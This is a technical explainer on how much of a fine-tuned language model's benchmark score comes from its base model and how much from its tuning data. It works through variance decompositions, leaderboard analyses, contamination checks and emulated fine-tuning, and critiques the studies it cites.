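Here μ is the mean of all scores, α_b is base b's average minus that mean, and δ_d is dataset d's average minus that mean. The interaction γ_bd is what remains of a cell's average after subtracting these three terms, and ε_bds is run s's score minus its cell's average.

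An invented experiment crosses three base models with three datasets, using two seeds for each pair. The table gives the average of each cell, where one run is 2 points above that average and the other is 2 points below.

| | Dataset X | Dataset Y | Dataset Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 30 | 29 | 31 | 30 |
| Base B | 52 | 63 | 59 | 58 |
| Base C | 56 | 61 | 69 | 62 |
| Average | 46 | 51 | 53 | 50 |

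The base effects are −20, +8 and +12, and the data effects are −4, +1 and +3. Without an interaction, base B would score 50 + 8 + 1 = 59 on dataset Y. It actually averages 63, so the interaction in that cell is +4.

The next step is to square each effect and add up the squares over all 18 runs:

- Base: 6 × (20² + 8² + 12²) = 3,648, because each base has six runs.
- Data: 6 × (4² + 1² + 3²) = 156.
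- Interaction: 2 × 72 = 144, where 72 is the sum of the nine squared interactions.
- Noise: 18 × 2² = 72.

Because every cell has the same number of runs, these four sums add up to the total, 4,020. Dividing each sum by the total gives 90.7% for the base, 3.9% for the data, 3.6% for the interaction and 1.8% for noise. Each share is called η² (eta squared), and *SafetyRepro* (2026) uses it to compare the effects of the model and the test setup on safety benchmarks.

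In small experiments η² tends to be too high, because luck also spreads out the averages. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) corrects for this with omega squared:

ω² = max(0, (SS_effect − df_effect · MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error)).

SS is a sum of squares, and df (degrees of freedom) is the number of values that can vary freely. MS_error is the noise sum of squares divided by its df, here 72 / 9 = 8. The interaction has 2 × 2 = 4 df, so its corrected share is (144 − 4 × 8) / 4,028 = 2.8%. This correction would be impossible with one run per cell, because all the noise would count as interaction.

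A small interaction can still matter to a developer. In the example, Y is the best dataset for base B, but Z is the best for base C. Training base C on Y instead of Z would lower its score by 8 points.

### Why the shares change

Base A is responsible for most of the base's 90.7%, because it trails far behind the other two. Leaving it out changes the shares completely, although the remaining 12 runs are the same. They also change if the experimenter analyses gains over the untuned models instead of final scores. Suppose the untuned bases score 20, 50 and 58:

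| | Final scores, all bases | Final scores, without A | Gains, all bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90.7% | 12.2% | 23.1% |
| Data | 3.9% | 57.1% | 32.2% |
| Interaction | 3.6% | 18.4% | 29.8% |
| Noise | 1.8% | 12.2% | 14.9% |

Subtracting each base model's untuned score from its fine-tuned scores shifts that model's row by a constant. The data effects and interactions stay the same size in points, but the base effect now measures how much each model gains from fine-tuning, which varies far less across models than the fine-tuned scores do.

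*TabReliBench* (2026) found a similar change in real results for models that predict from tables of data. When the models were similar, differences between test datasets accounted for most of the variation. In a wider comparison, the model and the interaction accounted for larger shares when the task was to predict a number.

A developer choosing between B and C should therefore ignore the 90.7%, since A isn't an option.

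### A thousand models of similar size

Harada and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments of this kind. They used 12 base models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters each, four each for English, Chinese and Japanese. Some were related, such as Llama 3 and two versions of it with further pretraining in Chinese or Japanese. The ten datasets, all in English, included three general instruction sets (Alpaca, LIMA and UltraChat), two code sets and two maths sets. The other three were parts of FLAN, which recasts older language-processing datasets as instructions.

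The experimenters tuned each base with both full-parameter tuning and LoRA, on 1,000 examples from each dataset and on all the datasets combined. They did extra runs on three bases, including some with 20,000 examples and some that left one dataset out of the combined mix. Of the 1,070 runs, 1,059 succeeded. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks covering maths, programming, knowledge, exam questions and instruction following. They report mainly on ten bases, because testing conditions were inconsistent for Gemma2-9B and Swallow-Mistral-7B.

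The main results are gains over each untuned base, as in the last column of the invented example. Alpaca and UltraChat helped on most benchmarks. The maths datasets helped mainly on the two maths tests, while the code dataset Magicoder helped on programming and a wider range of other tests. FLAN lowered most scores but raised those on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, probably because FLAN includes that test's training set and so made the task familiar. The examples in FLAN's knowledge part average only 22 words, which may have taught the models to answer too briefly for tests that require written reasoning steps or a full reply.

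Harada and colleagues used 1,000 examples from each dataset and found that LIMA gave no substantial gain over Alpaca or UltraChat. Length doesn't explain the result, since examples average 392 words in LIMA, 397 in UltraChat and 122 in Alpaca. LIMA's careful selection apparently brings little advantage on benchmarks when the datasets are equally large. This doesn't contradict the original LIMA study, which used a much larger base model and relied on human preferences, while Harada and colleagues used mostly tests with correct answers.

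The averages across base models show which datasets helped most, but not by how many points, because the experimenters rescaled the scores on each benchmark to run from −1 to 1.

They also ran a principal component analysis of the gains and found that about five components explained over 90% of the variance. They take this as a sign that datasets affect different bases in similar ways, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The analysis put all the bases' results in one table with a column for each of the 12 benchmarks, so there could be at most 12 components. Five would explain 42% of the variance even if all 12 benchmarks varied equally and independently. The result mostly shows that gains on some benchmarks rise and fall together, which is unsurprising because three of the 12 are MMLU, a Japanese translation of it and a similar Chinese exam.

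A separate comparison gives more direct evidence about the interaction between base and data. For each base, the experimenters calculated how similarly each pair of datasets affected the benchmarks and how similarly each pair of benchmarks responded to the datasets, then compared these patterns between bases. The relations between benchmarks were much the same on every base, while the relations between datasets varied significantly more (p < 0.01). The p-value is too low, because the 45 pairs of bases are not independent (each base appears in nine of them). The near-duplicate exams also make the benchmarks look more consistent. Even so, the difference suggests that the interaction is real.

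Base models from the same family had similar patterns of gains, and the main pretraining language made little difference. The similarity within families is also evidence that the gains aren't just noise, which matters because the study doesn't report repeated runs with different seeds.

Family mattered even more on a map that placed 757 tuned models by the probabilities they gave to text from 1,950 test questions. The models clustered almost perfectly by base and only weakly by training data. Harada and colleagues conclude that the base affects a model's internal representation more than the dataset does. That seems right for models tuned on so little data, but closeness on the map doesn't measure quality. Two models from one family can be close together and still differ by ten points on a maths test. The map therefore doesn't show how much of the final score comes from the base and how much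 from the data, and the study doesn't calculate that split.

The biggest weakness is that the experimenters compared 96 combinations of training settings only on Llama3-8B, then used the best settings for every base. Some of the differences between bases could come from settings that suited Llama better. All the models also had to answer in the same prompt format, so a base that handled it badly before tuning could gain from almost any dataset. Both problems would exaggerate the interaction.

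### Do good datasets stay good on other bases?

*OpenDataArena* (2025), a project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, ranks public fine-tuning datasets. The team used more than 120 datasets, 22 benchmarks and over 600 training runs on three bases: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. It aims to make the dataset the only variable by fixing the settings for each base. The exception is datasets with long chains of reasoning, for which the team raises the maximum length from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens and increases the learning rate by half for Llama and tenfold for Qwen2.5.

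Qwen3 had the highest median score in every domain, followed by Qwen2.5, with Llama generally last. For these medians, the team analysed only datasets that ranked among the top 50 in a domain, which makes the choice of data look less important than it would be for a developer picking from all 120.

For 23 datasets, the team compared the rankings on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 using Spearman's correlation:

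| Domain | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| Maths | 0.902 |
| Science | 0.354 |
| Programming | 0.281 |
| General | −0.323 |
| Overall | 0.440 |

With 23 datasets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to be distinguishable from zero. The maths rankings therefore clearly agree, the overall rankings agree somewhat, and the rankings in the other three domains show no reliable correlation.

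The team attributes the negative figure for general tasks to saturation, meaning that Qwen3 had already learned what these datasets teach. The learning rate could also explain it. The only published training settings for Qwen3 are for long reasoning, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the team also used them for datasets with short answers, Qwen3 trained on those at ten times Qwen2.5's rate. The changes in rank on general tasks fit this explanation. A set of maths solutions by GPT-4o fell from first on Qwen2.5 to 20th on Qwen3, and one of the short-answer Tulu 3 sets fell from third to 22nd. Light-R1-SFT, which has long reasoning, rose from 17th to third. Testing for saturation would require tuning the learning rate for short answers on both bases.

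Leaked test questions could push the correlations the other way, because a contaminated dataset can rank highly on every base model and so make the rankings agree. The team traced the sources of popular datasets and found that Big-Math-RL-Verified draws on Omni-MATH and that DeepCoder-Preview-Dataset includes LiveCodeBench v5, both of which are among the project's 22 tests.

*OpenDataArena* doesn't give a rank correlation for Llama, but it does report scores for AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a large collection of reasoning traces (worked solutions written by a model). It ranked first in maths on both Llama and Qwen2.5. Subtracting the reported gains gives the untuned scores:

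| Base | Maths before | Maths after | Programming before | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 74.5 | 29.1 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7 | 77.4 | 50.2 | 68.7 |

The gap in maths accuracy shrank from 23.7 points to 2.9. The ceiling on accuracy doesn't explain this, because the gap also shrank in log-odds, from 1.24 to 0.16.

LIMO, a small dataset of 817 mathematical reasoning examples, scored well on gain per example but made Llama worse at maths. The team suggests that weaker base models need more repetition in their data to learn reliably.

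Better data has also produced large gains on a fixed base. On Qwen2.5, maths datasets released in 2023 led to average scores of around 35, below the untuned model's 39.7. Datasets from the third quarter of 2025 averaged about 56. Programming datasets showed no steady improvement.

A follow-up, *Closing the Data Loop* (2026), used the leaderboard to build two new datasets and reports that they beat strong open alternatives on several base models. The rankings therefore seem to carry over across base models well enough to guide dataset construction, though finding the best dataset for a given base still requires testing.

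### Reasoning traces from eleven teachers

In the cleanest recent experiment, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), Yang, Lai and colleagues crossed five base models (3 to 14 billion parameters) with 11 datasets. The datasets all cover the same 5,000 maths problems and differ only in the "teacher", the model that wrote the solutions. Each teacher solved the whole set three times, which gave three runs for each pairing of base model and dataset. They also searched for the best training settings for each base model.

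The table shows average scores on four maths tests for four of the teachers. The last row is for a mix with one set of solutions from each of the 11 teachers.

| Teacher | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
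| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
| All 11 (55,000 examples) | 72.7 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 58.9 | 35.3 |

Across the 55 combinations of one base and one teacher, the base accounts for 90.7% of the variance in scores and the data for 8.6%. The remaining 0.7% is interaction between the two and noise left after averaging the three runs.

These shares depend on which bases and teachers are included, as in the invented example. With only Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B in the table, the base's share drops to 31% and the data's rises to 68%. Removing Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, the worst teacher for every base, lowers the data's share in the full table from 8.6% to 4.5%.

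Yang and colleagues conclude that the fit between data and student is critical. Their table supports a more modest version of that claim. Spearman's correlation between two bases' rankings of the teachers ranges from 0.69 to 0.96, averaging 0.85, which is close to the *OpenDataArena* figure for maths. A developer who picked QwQ-32B as the teacher for every base would lose at most about 1.5 points compared with the best single teacher for that base.

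The best choice of teacher can depend on the base model. Qwen3 14B scored 2.5 points higher when trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions than on Qwen3-8B's, but Qwen2.5 3B scored 4.6 points lower. The students' results correlated only weakly with the teacher's own maths score (0.23 on average). *In Good GRACEs* (2025) also suggests that the best-performing teacher is not always the best choice. Compared with using that teacher, its method of choosing among 15 teachers improved the results of students with 1 to 3 billion parameters by 7% on GSM8K and 2% on MATH.

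The interaction is so small partly because all 11 datasets have the same problems and the same size. The 55,000-example mix has the same problems but 11 times as many solutions. Compared with training on QwQ-32B's solutions alone, training on the mix raised Llama's score by 14.4 points and lowered Qwen3 14B's by 4.7. Because these effects have opposite signs, rescaling the scores can't remove the interaction. Adding the mix to the table roughly doubles the interaction's share, to 1.5%.

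Llama's gain also helps to explain why the base model seems to matter so much more here than in *OpenDataArena*. Llama 3.1 8B trailed Qwen2.5 7B by 24.9 points after training on 5,000 solutions from QwQ-32B, and by 12.7 points after training on 55,000 from all the teachers. In *OpenDataArena* it trailed by only 2.9 points after training on AM-Thinking, whose maths part has 558,000 examples. The two projects used different tests, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable, but the gap narrows so much that the amount of data is probably the main reason.

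*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) compares pretrained Qwen2.5 models with versions that had no pretraining. Each model trained on either about 3.2 million maths question-and-answer pairs or about 2.6 million programming ones, for roughly 100 billion tokens per run. On hard maths and programming tests similar to the training data, the models without pretraining scored only slightly below the pretrained ones and above the base models before fine-tuning.

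That result qualifies the earlier finding that fine-tuning data does almost nothing without pretraining. On a narrow range of tests, enough fine-tuning data can replace most of the benefit of pretraining. But 100 billion tokens is enough for a small pretraining run, and few developers have millions of worked solutions in their own field.

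## Inferring the split from models already published

Training every base model on every dataset takes hundreds of runs, but developers have already published thousands of tuned models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that the AI company Hugging Face ran until March 2025, scored more than 4,500 of them on the same six benchmarks. An analyst can use these scores to look for the effects of base and data without training anything. These effects are hard to separate because developers chose their own bases and data instead of assigning them at random.

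Researchers who release a new dataset often tune a recent base model on it and report that the result beats an older model built on a weaker base. The scores in Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, show that the stronger base alone can produce such a gain. On the leaderboard's hard maths test, instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B averaged 11%, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 29% without tuning. If tuning Qwen2.5-14B on a new dataset had left its score unchanged, that dataset would still have looked 18 points better than the data used to tune the Llama models.

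Averaging over many models doesn't help if the better base is more common with one dataset. In this invented example, each dataset has ten models:

| | Strong base | Weak base | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset X | 60 (8 models) | 30 (2 models) | 54 |
| Dataset Y | 64 (2 models) | 34 (8 models) | 40 |

Models trained on dataset Y score 4 points higher than those trained on dataset X when either base is used, yet X leads by 14 points overall. The strength of the base is a confounder because it affects the score and is also related to the choice of data. Comparing only models with the same base removes this confounder, but it doesn't remove differences in training settings.

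Public models rarely come with a full record of their tuning data, so analysts often estimate the effect of fine-tuning in general. Jin and colleagues compared tuned and untuned models at equal pretraining compute and averaged the differences over the range of compute. Fine-tuning appeared to raise scores by 13.9 points on IFEval and 3.7 on hard maths, and to lower them by 4.4 on MMLU-Pro.

Base models pretrained with similar amounts of compute can still differ in ability. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B took similar amounts, but before tuning Llama scored 5% on hard maths and Qwen scored 23%. If people who care about maths mostly tune Qwen, this method wrongly attributes some of Qwen's initial advantage to fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues give a similar example and doubt that the assumption the method needs holds in practice.

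### Three abilities behind six tests

Their main analysis groups the models by base and asks which abilities fine-tuning changes. Besides IFEval, MMLU-Pro and hard maths (the level 5 problems of the MATH collection), the leaderboard has BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a varied set of reasoning tasks, GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which requires reasoning about long stories. Scores on the six tests rise and fall together so closely that three principal components explain about 97% of their variance. This suggests the model

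x = Gz,

where x is a model's six scores, z is its level on three latent (unobserved) abilities, and the mixing matrix G gives the weight of each ability in each test.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is a precedent for this idea. It reports a factor analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, which found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. But when an analysis pools models with different bases, a factor may partly reflect that some bases are better at many tasks.

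Jin and colleagues matched 3,360 leaderboard models to their base models and repeated the component analysis for each of the eight most common bases. For five of these bases, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the three components spanned almost the same space. The other three, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, differed clearly from those five.

Grouping models by base also improved predictions. In one test, the researchers hid about half of the Qwen2.5-14B models' scores on three benchmarks and estimated them from the remaining scores. For 19 of the 20 possible choices of three benchmarks, estimates based only on Qwen2.5-14B models had a lower average error than estimates based on the whole leaderboard, which has over ten times as many models.

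### How several bases reveal the order of abilities

The next step is a causal model in which some abilities feed into others. For each base,

z₁ = s₁
z₂ = w₁₂z₁ + s₂
z₃ = w₁₃z₁ + w₂₃z₂ + s₃.

The sources s₁, s₂ and s₃ are independent influences on the three abilities, such as different kinds of fine-tuning. A change in the first ability affects the other two, but a change in the third affects neither of the others. The weights w may differ between base models, but G must be the same for all of them.

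Independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals, can recover the sources for one base model from the scores of its tuned models, provided the sources don't follow a normal distribution. To identify which source belongs to the first ability, the analyst needs several base models.

A case with two abilities shows why. Let h₁ and h₂ be the combinations of test scores that give z₁ and z₂. If w₁₂ is 0.5 for base A, its two sources are h₁ and h₂ − 0.5h₁. If w₁₂ is 2 for base B, its sources are h₁ and h₂ − 2h₁. Only h₁ appears for both bases, so it must give the first ability. If w₁₂ were 0.5 for both, they would have the same two sources and the order would remain unknown.

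With three abilities, the algorithm finds the combination that all bases share, removes it from the others and looks for the next shared one. Real scores never match exactly, so it tries every ordering of the sources for each base, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 sets of orderings for four bases, and keeps the set that fits best. Once it has h₁, h₂ and h₃, it can compute the mixing matrix G.

Even perfect data would not determine the abilities uniquely, because the second could contain any amount of the first, and the third any amount of the first two, without changing the fit. Jin and colleagues chose the version of each ability that best matched a single benchmark, so the close matches for the second and third abilities partly result from that choice.

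### General reasoning, instruction following and maths

The final analysis covers more than 1,500 models tuned from Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Jin and colleagues left out Qwen2-7B, the fifth base with similar components, because the causal model fitted better without it. They interpret the first ability as general reasoning, since it follows scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro most closely. They interpret the second as instruction following and the third as advanced maths.

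General reasoning seems to come mostly from pretraining. Across models, an S-shaped curve in pretraining compute, plus a constant for tuned models, explained 57% of the variance in BBH scores. The constant was −1.7 points. Fine-tuning models directly on BBH improved their scores on it only marginally. On IFEval, the same formula explained only 36% of the variance, and the constant was +12.8 points.

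In the causal model, better instruction following should also raise maths scores. To check this, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the IFEval prompts, with answers by GPT-4. The training set had roughly 500 examples, according to the study's project page (2025).

| Base | IFEval before | IFEval after | Hard maths before | Hard maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
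| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

Maths scores rose only for the two Qwen models. The project page also lists Llama-3-8B among the models that gained, but the paper's figures show no change. The causal model allows a weaker effect for Llama, whose weight from instruction following to maths is about 0.3, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for Qwen. But Llama's IFEval score rose about twice as much as Qwen's, so its maths score should have risen by a similar amount to Qwen's. However, the IFEval gains are hard to interpret because the models trained on the test's prompts.

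Where maths scores rose, Jin and colleagues suggest that the tuned models had got better at giving answers in the required form. As with the untuned baselines described earlier, such a gain is weak evidence that the data taught the models any mathematics.

The link between the second and third abilities is also less informative than their labels suggest. The formula for the second, "instruction following", gives the IFEval score a weight of 0.93 and the hard maths score 0.77. The third ability is almost exactly the hard maths score, so the causal link is partly between that score and itself.

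### How stable the causal order is

When Jin and colleagues added two more bases, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, whose principal components resembled those of the original four, the second and third abilities stayed much the same. The first changed from general reasoning to a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills. For the original bases, each of two different combinations of scores is nearly the same from base to base, and the algorithm can return either as the first ability. This is close to the case of equal weights in the example above. The claim that general reasoning comes first therefore depends on the choice of bases.

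The result also depends on which models are in the sample. When the researchers removed models that scored lower on average than their untuned base, the fit got much worse, and the estimated weight from general reasoning to instruction following for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 1.70 to −0.18. Selecting models by their average score can itself cause such a change, because a model that is weak in one ability must be strong in another to stay in the sample.

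When applied to three maths subjects in MMLU, the method placed college maths as the first ability, with elementary and high-school maths depending on it. Few people would accept that models learn maths in that order. The evidence that fine-tuning changes IFEval scores far more than BBH scores is much stronger than the evidence for any causal chain between abilities.

### The best that anyone has got from a base

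A follow-up by the same group drops the causal chain and estimates headroom. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only 2% of tuned models exceed, as a function of the base's pretraining compute C:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−a − β log₁₀ C)).

This is more useful to a developer than an average over all attempts. It is also steadier than the single best score, which tends to rise as more people try.

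At 10²⁴ operations, the estimate was 83% on IFEval, 54% on hard maths and 56% on MMLU-Pro. Untuned base models were close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on the other two tests. Fine-tuning and other post-training therefore seem able to improve maths and instruction following much more than broad knowledge.

The curve stayed fairly stable over time on four of the six tests, but kept rising on hard maths. In a related analysis by model size, the estimated score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on hard maths between the earliest and latest models, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Model size does not measure the amount or quality of pretraining text, so newer base models may account for much of this rise, and it can't be credited to better tuning data alone.

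### Unclear parentage

All these methods require knowing which base each model came from. The leaderboard has a column for this, but the entry is usually another tuned model. Jin and colleagues looked for the original base in model names, then in the architecture and number of parameters. They could not identify it for 1,216 of the 4,576 models. Some of their matches could also be wrong, since Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same architecture and size.

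Misidentifying the model that fine-tuning started from can greatly distort the estimated effect of the training data. Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 61% on IFEval, compared with 33% for the untuned base. If someone tunes one of these versions on a small dataset but reports Qwen2.5-7B as the base, readers will attribute the earlier tuning's gain of about 28 points to the small dataset.

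Many models also have more than one parent, because developers can merge models by combining their weights, often without further training. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, traced the ancestry of leaderboard models through tags and merge files on their public pages. Of the 105 Qwen2.5-7B descendants they used to train their predictor, 60 were merges. A merge has no single dataset d to enter in P(b, d), and it isn't an independent observation because it shares weights with other models in the sample.

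Parentage helps predict a model's scores. Tamura and colleagues predicted each model's scores by averaging those of its close relatives. Among Qwen2.5-7B descendants, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.61 on MuSR, 0.43 on GPQA and 0.18 on IFEval. They conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction following more than knowledge or complex reasoning. This fits Jin and colleagues' results, but with 18 test models, a correlation below about 0.47 can't be distinguished from zero. In a test on 200 models from many families, the correlations for MuSR (0.38) and IFEval (0.37) were about the same.

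### Models that nobody published

Developers are more likely to publish a model that improved on its base. Suppose fine-tuning two bases on the same dataset has no effect on average, but results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points for the first base and 2 points for the second. If developers publish only the runs that gained, the average published gain will be about 4 points for the first base and 1.6 for the second. The first base will seem to benefit more from fine-tuning, even though neither benefits on average.

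The leaderboard is not that selective, since it includes many models that did worse than their base. A base's popularity also affects its estimates. The project page suggests that people choose Qwen bases more often because the gains after tuning are large and easy to see. More attempts make the estimates for Qwen more precise, but if skilled teams also prefer Qwen, its results will partly reflect their skill.

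Zhang, Jin and colleagues checked whether the leaderboard was unusual by testing another 2,400 models that had never appeared on it, released between April 2024 and March 2026. Their curves still marked the upper limit of scores on most tests, with hard maths the main exception. This suggests that the choice of which public models get listed didn't distort the curves much, but the check doesn't cover runs that developers deleted. If only the better half of all runs became public, a score exceeded by 2% of public models would be exceeded by only 1% of all runs, and a developer making an ordinary effort would usually fall short of it.

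### Test questions in the pretraining data

Even with correct parentage and every run on record, the scores can mislead if a base saw the test questions in pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked this by giving models the first 60% of a problem's text and asking them to continue. They counted how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem exactly:

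| Base | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Skill at maths can't explain how a model answers a question it hasn't fully seen. There were no exact matches on the two newest tests, which appeared after Qwen2.5's release. These results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining data contained many of the MATH-500 problems.

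Contamination makes a base model look stronger, and it can also make fine-tuning data look better, because training that teaches only the expected format may be enough to bring out memorized answers. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers at random. Its MATH-500 score still rose noticeably, while the same training did little for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or made it worse. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from what the base model already had. Much of the gain only reversed a drop caused by the chat template.

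The leaderboard's hard maths problems come from the same MATH collection as MATH-500. Qwen's lead over Llama before tuning and its gains after training on IFEval prompts could therefore both come partly from memorization, though nobody has measured how much.

Researchers usually avoid leaked questions by testing models on problems created after their training data was collected. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps from random numbers. On 5-step and 10-step problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when correct answers earned higher rewards, but did not improve reliably with random rewards. With correct rewards, it also surpassed the best of its 16 attempts before this training, but Llama did not. So Qwen seems to be better at maths than Llama even without leaked questions.

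The contrast with MATH-500 does not prove that memorization explains the whole effect of random rewards, because long arithmetic differs from competition maths in other ways. New competition problems make a closer comparison. If the old and new problems are of the same kind and difficulty, the gap between two base models on the old problems minus their gap on the new ones estimates the advantage from contamination. Testing the tuned models on both sets similarly shows roughly how much of the gain from fine-tuning depends on contamination. However, a model can still have an advantage on new problems because its training made it familiar with that kind of task.

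Zhang, Jin and colleagues used a similar comparison to look for leaks of AIME 2025. They predicted each model's AIME 2025 score from its MATH-500 score, both in log-odds, and tested whether models released after the exam did better than predicted. Across 90 models, the newer ones did better than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The test could easily miss small leaks, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. If newer models had also memorized more of MATH-500, their predicted AIME scores would be too high, which would hide some of the contamination.

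## Splitting one fine-tuned model by its outputs, hidden states and weights

Leaderboard scores show how often a tuned model is right, but not how it differs from its base on a particular question. An analyst who has both models can compare their next-token probabilities, hidden states or weights. In each case, the tuned model equals its base plus a difference. This split is exact by definition, but it isn't informative until someone shows that the difference has a meaning of its own. A good test is to add the difference to another base and see what happens.

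### Adding a small model's tuning to a large base

For a token y that follows a text x, the tuned model's log-probability is

log p_tuned(y | x) = log p_base(y | x) + [log p_tuned(y | x) − log p_base(y | x)].

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, took the two parts from models of different sizes. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, adds the difference between a small tuned model and its base to a large base:

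log p_emulated = log p_large base + log p_small tuned − log p_small base − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a guess at how the large base would behave after the same fine-tuning, without anyone having to train it.

In an invented example, the prompt is a question about the capital of Australia, and only three next tokens are possible. One of them, "What", would start another question.

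| Next token | Small base | Small tuned | Tuned divided by base | Large base | Emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 10% | 30% | 3 | 36% | 84% |
| Sydney | 20% | 60% | 3 | 4% | 9% |
| What | 70% | 10% | 1/7 | 60% | 7% |

Fine-tuning has taught the small model to answer the question, but it favours the wrong city. The large base model gives the right city a higher probability than the wrong one, but its most likely continuation is another question. Multiplying the large base model's probabilities by the factors in the fourth column gives 1.08, 0.12 and 0.086. Dividing these by their sum, 1.286, gives the emulated probabilities, which make Canberra by far the most likely continuation.

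The method assumes that fine-tuning changes a token's log-probability by the same amount on either base, apart from the adjustment by Z, so that base and tuning do not interact on the log-probability scale. The emulated model is the prediction for the large tuned model under this assumption. If someone has tuned the large base on the same data, the gap between that model and the emulated one shows how far the assumption fails.

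Mitchell and colleagues justify the formula with a result from reinforcement learning. Any tuned model is optimal for some reward, given a penalty for moving away from the base, and that reward is proportional to the difference between the tuned model's log-probabilities and the base's. They describe the base's log-probabilities as the knowledge from pretraining and the difference as the abilities gained in fine-tuning. That description needs evidence from experiments, because the mathematics holds for any two models with the same vocabulary, even unrelated ones.

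### Facts follow the base, helpfulness follows the tuning

Mitchell and colleagues used the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large bases of 65, 70 and 180 billion, respectively. In each family, they compared four models that covered every combination of base size and tuning size. Two were ordinary tuned models, one small and one large. The other two were emulated by combining the large base with the difference between the small tuned and base models, and the small base with the difference between the large tuned and base models.

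Each model answered 256 everyday prompts from a set of chatbot dialogues and 256 questions from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 checked the answers for factual errors and estimated the chance that a critical user would be satisfied.

Scores were scaled so that the small tuned model got 0 and the large tuned model got 1. On average across model families and datasets, adding the difference between the small tuned and base models to the large base model raised factual accuracy to nearly 0.7 but improved helpfulness less. Adding the large pair's difference to the small base model mostly improved helpfulness. Factual accuracy therefore depended mainly on the size of the base model, and helpfulness mainly on the size of the models that supplied the tuning.

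The larger base substantially changed the probabilities of only a few tokens. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the emulated model and the small tuned model gave similar probabilities to most words but differed sharply on the number of calories. This fits the idea that the larger base mostly contributed facts.

The weak point is the measurement of factual accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with crowd workers' on 100 answers, of which GPT-4 marked about half as containing an error. The two agreed on whether an answer had any error only 61% of the time, while random labels would agree about half the time. The researchers then carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them. GPT-4 was probably the better judge, but the figure of 0.7 is still rough. The comparison is also uneven for Llama 1, because the largest available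 tuned model had 33 billion parameters and the large base model had 65 billion.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, got a similar pattern on tests that mostly have correct answers. Emulation normally requires all the models to divide text into the same tokens. Their method converts each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, a smaller unit that all the models share. They could therefore add the difference between a tuned OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and its base to Llama 3.1 8B:

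| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B tuned | Llama base with OLMo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the larger base added nothing to the small tuned model's score. On GSM8K, combining the two models scored more than 20 points higher than either model alone, so the base and the tuning each contributed something the other lacked.

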